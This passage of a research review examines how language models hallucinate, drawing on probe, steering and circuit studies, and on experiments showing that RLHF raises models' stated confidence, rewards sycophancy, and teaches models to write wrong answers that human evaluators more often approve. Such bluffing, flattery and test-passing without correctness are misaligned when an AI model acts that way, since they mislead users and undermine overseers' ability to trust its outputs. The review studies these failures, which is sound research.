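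But the sorting doesn't guarantee the low scores on associated errors. If the hidden states contained a strong signal of truth that was separate from recall, a probe could have used it to tell these errors from correct answers, even if both groups depended on the subject to a similar degree. The probes found at most a weak signal. This agrees with an earlier finding by Orgad and colleagues, who trained probes to recognise different patterns of error in repeated samples. Questions on which a model kept giving the same wrong answer were among the hardest to identify (AUROC 0.59 to 0.67), while questions that drew many different answers were among the easiest (0.84 to 0.90).

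A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test. A detector that scores 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones will score 0.81 if the two are equally common. Including more obscure subjects raises the score because fewer of the errors are associated ones. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly a third of all errors. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often than those subjects would appear in a random sample from a database.

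Cheang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the Volvo example, in which a probe ranked the right answers above a tempting association, but this may be because the two studies examine different stages of the computation. Cheang and colleagues follow it up to the point where the model produces an answer, while Gekhman and colleagues give the model a complete answer and read the resulting hidden state. A model may be able to check "Volvo Buses" against stored facts once it has those words as input, even if its earlier states didn't separate the right answer from the association. This explanation fits the finding that P(True) and the probe both did better than the probability of generating an answer. It also doesn't require the model to have had the right answer ready when it gave another. Running Gekhman and colleagues' ranking test separately on associated errors would test the explanation.

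### What hidden states add to the output

The word "hidden" also implies that the information is missing from the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested how much hidden states add to a detector that already makes full use of the other available information. For their baseline, they trained a separate classifier on each of five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and generation signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They combined the classifiers' scores, then measured how much AUROC rose when they added a score from a hidden-state probe.

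The test covered two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its catalogue number. A reply counted as an error if it contained a number that doesn't exist, but not if it gave a real number for the wrong entry. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
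|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

For multiple choice, these baselines included the text of the chosen option but not the model's full reply. Llama usually explained its choice, and adding that explanation to the baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. On catalogue numbers, reading Qwen's hidden states differently raised its gain to 0.004, the same as Llama's. Li and colleagues therefore summarise the gains as about 0.004 for catalogue numbers and 0.039 for multiple choice.

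The figure of 0.004 is less informative than it seems, partly because the same invented numbers could appear in both the training and the test data, so the baseline could learn a list of fakes. For Qwen, the identity of the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. A detector would not have this advantage with invented numbers it had never seen, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how well the results carry over to new numbers. There was also little room for improvement, since the baseline for Llama was only 0.029 short of a perfect score. Hidden states closed about 14% of that gap, compared with about 17% of the corresponding gap on multiple choice with the full reply included. By this measure, the results on the two tasks differ much less than the figures of 0.004 and 0.039 suggest.

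The result is compatible with *Inside-Out* because the studies measure different things. An error detector compares answers to different questions, so it can succeed by learning which questions are hard. Difficulty doesn't help rank answers to a single question, because it is the same for all of them. A detector that measured only difficulty could have a high AUROC, but it would give all six answers to the Volvo question the same score and have a K of zero. Li and colleagues also judged only answers the models gave, whereas the most striking cases in *Inside-Out* concern answers the models never gave.

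The new test weakens one part of the case for hidden knowledge. The definition requires the internal score to beat every external score, but Gekhman and colleagues compared it with three. They trained their probe on labelled answers but used the model's external scores without any such training. A trained combination of output signals might narrow the 40% gap. Applying a baseline like Li and colleagues' to the *Inside-Out* questions would show by how much, if at all.

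Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a case in which most of the information that seemed hidden was in the model's output scores. They asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time and was right on 50%, because half the conclusions were valid. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

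The researchers then looked at the model's margin, its logit for "YES" minus its logit for "NO". The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin is usually about 5 for valid conclusions and about 3 for invalid ones. The model will always answer "YES", but moving the cut-off from 0 to 4 would make most of its answers right. Qwen3 0.6B behaved similarly. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.887, and a better cut-off, fitted on other logical structures, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076 for this model and by only 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

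A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. But the logic test shows that a false answer and a successful probe together do not establish that a model's knowledge is hidden. Villuri and colleagues also report that, when models write free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted errors on new tasks as well as or better than probes. They warn that automatic rules for marking answers can create a signal that looks like knowledge of truth. This warning applies more to Orgad and colleagues, who used such rules for most of their datasets, than to Gekhman and colleagues, who used a language model as a judge and checked its judgments against people's.

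### Invented names in long answers

All these tests use short answers, but an answer about a court case or a medical condition may contain dozens of claims, some true and some invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They asked models for long replies with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not.

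The probe estimates the probability that each token is part of something invented, and a whole name or date takes the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", the mistake may lie only in the final "02", and averaging over all the tokens would dilute that token's high score.

On long replies from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The probe also needs much less compute because it doesn't require repeated samples. AUROC rose to 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the model's earlier layers. These additions change the hidden states the probe uses, so the higher figure doesn't show how well a probe works on the original model.

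The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted known mistakes in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The system treated a detail as invented if the search found too little information to decide. Some true but obscure names were therefore probably labelled as invented, and a probe would score better on these by detecting obscurity.

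Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on one model could also detect fabrications in text written by other models. This spares developers expensive labelling, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A probe that works on another model's text can't be relying entirely on information encoded in the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues suggest that their probes capture general patterns of hallucination rather than signals specific to one model.

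*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this more directly for short answers. It compares two probes that predict whether a model's answer is right, one using that model's own hidden states and the other using a different model's. If models have private information about their own knowledge, the first probe should do better. It had no consistent advantage across the full datasets, but models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so another model's hidden states can also indicate which questions are difficult. On questions where the models disagreed, the probe using the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the same size as those in *Inside-Out*. In models of this size, much of what a probe detects is therefore how difficult a question is for models in general, and a smaller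 part is what the particular model knows.

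## Experiments that alter a model's internal state

A probe that predicts a model's errors doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it answers. To find out, researchers change the signal while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. The usual method, steering, adds a direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

Here *h* is the hidden state, *d* is a direction of length 1 and α is how far the state is moved along *d*. If *d* is the direction for "unfamiliar name" and adding it makes the model decline questions it would otherwise answer, then some later part of the model responds to that direction.

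The opposite test removes the direction:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), removing the part of *h* along *d* leaves (0, 4). If the model then stops declining to answer, it was relying on the signal.

Adding a signal to a model's internal state and removing one can both give misleading results. A large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with the effect of a similar-sized change in a random direction. A change far outside the normal range may also cause behaviour that the signal never causes by itself. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a signal can leave a second copy of the information in place.

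### Known and unknown names

Some of the best evidence that models use an internal signal for not knowing something comes from experiments with names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

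They looked for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Training penalises the autoencoder for each *a* that isn't zero, so only a few directions are active at any token. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then chose the features that scored high on all four types of name.

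In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

The researchers next asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined some of them. When they added the unknown-name direction, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed that direction from the output that each of the model's components adds to the hidden states, the model refused much less often. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model hallucinate. The model normally declined a question about a non-existent player, Wilson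 Brown, but it made up an answer when they added this direction.

The removal result is more convincing than the addition result because the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, which is a very large change. Removal shows that the model was using the direction even when nothing was added.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. If so, pretraining gives the model a signal for unfamiliar names, and later training connects that signal to refusing to answer.

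The same directions also affect recall. Certain attention heads copy facts from the end of a name to the place where the model produces its answer. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended more to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention, even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. Wrongly marking a name as unknown can therefore interfere with retrieving the fact as well as with whether the model answers.

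Steering affected Gemma 2 2B's self-reports less than its refusals. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted this preference in the expected direction, but the known-name feature had only a slight effect. The model therefore had a signal that influenced its refusals, but its direct answers about what it knew were still poor.

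### The default "can't answer" pathway

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split the model's computation into features and mapped which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced a particular word.

One prompt asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't recognise. Without chat formatting, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is reasonable for a text predictor, since the name of a sport nearly always follows those words. In a chat, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

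The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so declining appears to be Haiku's default in any conversation. "Unfamiliar name" features activate the group further, and they seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. A familiar name turns off the default to decline. Features specific to Michael Jordan, for example, activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

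The researchers tested this account by forcing features on or off.

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | None | Declines |
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known answer" forced on | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known answer" suppressed | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
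| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" forced on | Not enough to make it decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | Gives a paper he didn't write |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" strongly suppressed | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy question shows how this mechanism can produce a hallucination. Haiku credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default refusal.

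Suppose the default pushes Haiku towards declining with a strength of 3, and recognising a name pushes back with a strength of 9 for Jordan, 4 for Karpathy and 0 for Batkin. Haiku will answer the questions about Jordan and Karpathy, although it has a stored answer only for Jordan. Once it starts answering about Karpathy, it produces a plausible guess, such as a famous deep learning paper, because he is a deep learning researcher.

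The Anthropic researchers had to activate the features much more strongly than normal, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The failure to make Haiku decline the Jordan question also contrasts with the result in Gemma 2 2B, where the unknown-name direction alone was enough to make the model decline. The two models may combine these signals differently, or the features in Haiku may capture less of the relevant signal.

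### Shifting hidden states towards truth

Name features affect whether a model answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, an early attempt to make the answers themselves more truthful, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered Meta's LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

They paired the questions with true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all, and trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. They selected the 48 best heads and shifted their outputs at every token of the reply:

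x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. The strength α was 15, so a head with a σ of 0.2 would shift by 3 units.

The main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions. Each cell gives the percentages before and after the intervention.

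| Model | True × informative | True | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The direction of steering mattered, because random directions raised LLaMA's combined score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. But the share of questions on which the model assigned the true answer a higher probability than any false one (last column) improved much less than the other measures. Alpaca's combined score doubled while this share rose by four points, which suggests that steering changed the kind of answer the model wrote more than its ability to tell true answers from false ones.

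Steering also reduced the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers. Stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment". Vicuna became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its average loss rising from 2.63 to 3.36. For LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering, with a combined score of 49.5%. Using both raised the score to 51.4%.

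Li and colleagues then applied the same shifts to other benchmarks. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, the shifts raised the rate at which LLaMA chose the true answer from 46.6% to 51.3%. On TriviaQA the rate rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. In these tests LLaMA chose between a correct answer and a false one written by GPT-4, so it did not have to recall the answer unaided.

TruthfulQA is a favourable test for steering because a model's training data often contains both a popular misconception and its correction, and steering can favour one over the other. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

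### Detecting errors without correcting them

A direction that detects truth well may steer a model poorly. In the LLaMA experiments, steering along the trained probes' weights gave a combined score of 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for steering along the difference between averages. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger form of this problem, in which a direction helps flag errors but fixes none of them.

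In one experiment, researchers gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction from the hidden states that preceded right and wrong answers. They then added or subtracted this direction at one layer, just before the answer began, at strengths of one, two and three standard deviations. Across all 42 combinations of model, strength and sign, no wrong answer became right.

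This doesn't contradict the earlier gains on TruthfulQA, because the intervention was much weaker. Roy and colleagues made a single push of at most three standard deviations, while inference-time intervention shifted 48 heads by 15 standard deviations at every token. Their probes also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73, which made the probe directions unpromising for steering. For the five largest models, the probability a model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did.

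The exact zero is a little suspicious, because Roy and colleagues also report it when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones by chance, so some detail of the procedure may have contributed to the result.

Still, such steering is likely to fail on many questions. If the hidden state registers only that the answer is missing, reversing that signal can't provide the answer. It may instead produce a confident guess, as it did when Haiku named a sport for Michael Batkin. Such a signal is more useful for making a model abstain, but Roy and colleagues counted only wrong answers that became correct. Also, six of their seven models were base models, which had not been trained to recognize when to decline.

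### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons instead of directions. A neuron here is a unit in one of the model's feedforward networks, which process each token's hidden state separately between the attention steps. An active neuron adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output. The researchers measured each neuron's contribution as the size of what it adds divided by the size of the layer's total output.

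The H-Neurons study asked each model every trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the neurons' contributions, with a penalty that set most of the weights to zero. They gave the name "H-Neurons" to the neurons whose activity predicted a hallucination, which made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families.

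On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were right 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The classifiers using these neurons also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about made-up things, their accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama 3.3 70B to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises (such as a question about cats' feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when challenged, and obey harmful instructions. The trend had exceptions, including some models that became less compliant at intermediate factors. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they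 ask for at the expense of truth or safety.

If that is right, hallucination and flattery share part of their mechanism. But the intervention tests measured compliance, not how often models invent answers to ordinary factual questions, so the evidence that the neurons cause those inventions is weaker. Gao and colleagues also say that suppressing the neurons alone isn't an adequate fix, because the model has to remain useful.

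In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The neurons again predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia for Gemma. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of this small drop may not have depended on which neurons were chosen. Because the scoring counted refusals as wrong, the lower accuracy could also reflect more abstentions rather than more false answers.

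The H-Neurons weren't unique either. Of the 22 neurons that the method selected across three datasets, 19 were closely correlated with neurons it had left out. A classifier forced to use few inputs will pick one from a correlated group almost arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled data, it often selected different neurons. The signal is probably spread over many neurons, and the H-Neurons are only some of them.

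To find out when the signal arises, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on chat models to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still predicted hallucinations better than chance in all six. In most of the models, the H-Neurons' parameters had changed less during later training than those of other neurons. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination begins in pretraining, but it doesn't show that later training has no influence. A neuron can stay the same while the parts of the model that use its output change. This seems to have happened with Gemma's name features, which existed in the base model but came to control refusals in the chat model.

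### Recognising a name is not checking a claim

A model can recognise a name before it has produced any claim about the person. It recognises Karpathy's name both in questions it can answer, such as what his field is, and in questions it can't, such as the title of one of his papers. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether Haiku's mechanism reflects any deeper knowledge of what it can answer or just a guess based on how familiar the names are.

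This limitation matters most for errors about well-known subjects, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues found that probes are poor at detecting these errors, which come from learned associations, and a check for familiar names would also miss them.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that may be closer to a judgement about the question. In a Gemma chat model, its activation between the question and the answer predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. This evidence is correlational, unlike the steering results for names.

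The circuit studies are also narrow. Ferrando and colleagues used short template questions about four types of name and repeated their main results in only one model outside the Gemma family, Llama 3.1 8B. The Anthropic team studied a handful of prompts in one model and chose examples where their method gave a clear picture, which it often doesn't. Their Karpathy example, which traces one hallucination in detail, shows that recognizing a name can lead the model to invent an answer, but not what share of hallucinations arise this way.

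## Experiments with human raters and feedback training

Researchers can make a model more or less willing to guess by altering its hidden states, but developers normally change its behaviour through training. Much of that training rewards replies that people approve of. Whether this reward encourages hallucination depends on how often people approve of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

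The numbers in this example are invented. A model has a 10% chance of answering a hard question correctly. Raters approve every correct answer, the half of wrong answers whose errors they miss, and 30% of abstentions. Answering therefore wins approval 55% of the time (10% from correct answers and 45% from undetected errors), while saying "I don't know" wins it 30% of the time. Training on approval would teach the model to bluff, even though nine in ten of its answers would be false.

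Better raters would reverse this. If they caught every error, answering would earn only 10%. In this example, answering breaks even when raters catch about 78% of errors.

In general, let *q* be the chance that the model's answer is right, *c* the share of wrong answers that raters catch, and *u* the share of abstentions they approve. Answering earns more approval than abstaining when

q + (1 − q)(1 − c) > u, or equivalently c < (1 − u)/(1 − q).

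Solving for *q* instead gives the correctness threshold that the raters create without intending to:

t = 1 − (1 − u)/c

With perfect raters, *t* equals *u*, so approving 30% of abstentions has the same effect as giving each abstention 0.3 points on a test. (Accuracy scoring is the case where *c* is 1 and *u* is 0.) If raters catch 90% of errors, the threshold drops from 30% to 22%, and if they catch 70%, it drops to zero. If they catch fewer than that, a model gets more approval by answering than by abstaining, even when it has no chance of being right.

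The formula treats *c* as fixed, but the wording of a reply can affect how many errors raters catch. Training can therefore raise approval by making answers more accurate or by making errors harder to notice.

### What raters notice and what they prefer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and a different group to rate the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

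This suggests that raters dislike a non-answer more than a false one. But any of the models could have written what was requested, so a refusal was merely unhelpful. Raters might judge an honest "I don't know" less harshly when the model cannot answer the question.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers again looked for factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers themselves also checked a subset of the texts.

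| Tone | Texts in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in authoritative texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Assuming every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious texts, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in authoritative ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 texts per tone, so each of their percentages rests on 6 to 14 faulty texts, and they knew what they were hoping to find. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the large gap between 57% and 9% supports the idea that *c* depends on tone.

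People also gave higher overall quality ratings to texts they perceived as more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), but this doesn't establish whether assertiveness made the texts seem better or good texts seemed more assertive.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar bias in four datasets of preference comparisons used to train a public reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore preferred plain statements to either, and they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

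A plain statement is enough to sound confident, though. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of an AI system's reply. People chose to rely on the system about 90% of the time when the reply began either plainly or with an expression of certainty, and about 10% of the time when it began with a hedge. Removing a hedge can therefore increase reliance on an answer as much as replacing it with "I'm certain" would.

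The differences in the preference data are small, and raters may have rejected hedged replies for their errors rather than for the hedging. When Zhou and colleagues encouraged nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. Hedged replies in the preference data may also have been wrong more often.

A reply can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to compare the replies in 15,000 preference pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model fitted to these features correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors,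 although no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

To test that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two kinds of reply to a user who stated one. One kind corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed persuasively. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was hard because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. But it was easier in another respect, because the crowdworkers didn't necessarily hold the misconception themselves, and someone who did might be less willing to accept the correction.

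### Whether reward models inherit the bias

The reward model that stands in for raters during RLHF may weaken or exaggerate their preferences. Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model trained on their four datasets with short replies about capital cities that began with different phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores follow the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies implies that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Nothing in the preference data suggests a preference that strong. The reward model may have exaggerated a mild bias, or it may score short replies erratically because its training texts were longer.

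Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They made two copies of each reply and added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the reply. The copies were otherwise identical, so the quality of the reply can't explain this. When the researchers added a high score to the worse of two different replies and a low score to the better one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than before. However, preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models had little chance to learn what such scores should mean.

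Sharma and colleagues used their set of misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the persuasive false reply above a brief correction 95% of the time, but the brief correction gave no explanation, so the reward model may have favoured detail rather than falsehood. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, though on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Training with this reward model would therefore favour true answers only weakly on such questions.

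### Confidence before and after feedback training

GPT-4's calibration worsened after pretraining. Among the older GPT-3 models, Zhou and colleagues found that the base and supervised versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite. The GPT-3 versions were successive commercial models, so differences other than RLHF may have contributed.

Later studies disagree on whether post-training always worsens calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that even base models with fewer than a billion parameters are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, and that post-training can break this calibration. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than their base versions, across model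 sizes and all three confidence measures. This comparison covers all of Qwen3's post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

Leng and colleagues did isolate it. They started from supervised versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and continued with RLHF in three ways. The first used ordinary prompts. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked the model to state its confidence. The third used the same prompts as the second but replaced the reward model with a corrected one, trained to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The table shows the expected calibration error of Llama's stated confidence, in percentage points, when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

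| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence prompts | Same prompts, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Maths word problems | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |

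Across tests with and without written reasoning, ordinary RLHF reduced Llama's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, although Leng and colleagues summarise the results by saying that it worsened calibration. For Mistral without written reasoning, the error rose in five of six tests, but by less than two points each time.

Llama seems to have become more confident and more accurate at once, which would explain why its calibration error fell. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On maths problems with written reasoning, Llama's confidence calculated this way rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. Its accuracy rose much more, from 54.8% to 73.9%, so its calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points even though its confidence had grown. By the same calculation, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, though never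 by more than 2.3 points.

The reward model's bias showed more directly when prompts asked for confidence. After training on these prompts, Llama stated an average confidence of about 99% to 100% on all six tests in the table, although it got only 10% of the maths problems right. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, meaning that its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

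Correcting the reward model lowered the calibration error on every test. Because the prompts were the same, this is good evidence that the ordinary reward model caused much of the overconfidence. But the AUROC was still only 0.49 to 0.61. The correction mostly lowered Llama's stated confidence, and did little to make it higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### More convincing wrong answers

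An answer can persuade a rater through its content as well as its stated confidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes the content of wrong answers more convincing to human raters. They used tasks with known answers, so they could measure correctness and approval separately.

For reading comprehension, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Each of 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but it was too long for most people to read in that time. For programming, a model with seven billion parameters wrote solutions to algorithm problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know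 whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward models for reading comprehension. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that students relied on a few simple tests, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

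| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easy program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments while correctness barely improved. To compare how convincing the errors were, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators caught 59% of these errors before RLHF and 35% after it in the first experiment, 53% and 30% in the second, and 70% and 52% in the third. Even before RLHF, no group caught the 78% that would have made abstaining worthwhile in the invented example.

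Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes on the answers produced after RLHF, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible people. They also didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs produced after RLHF.

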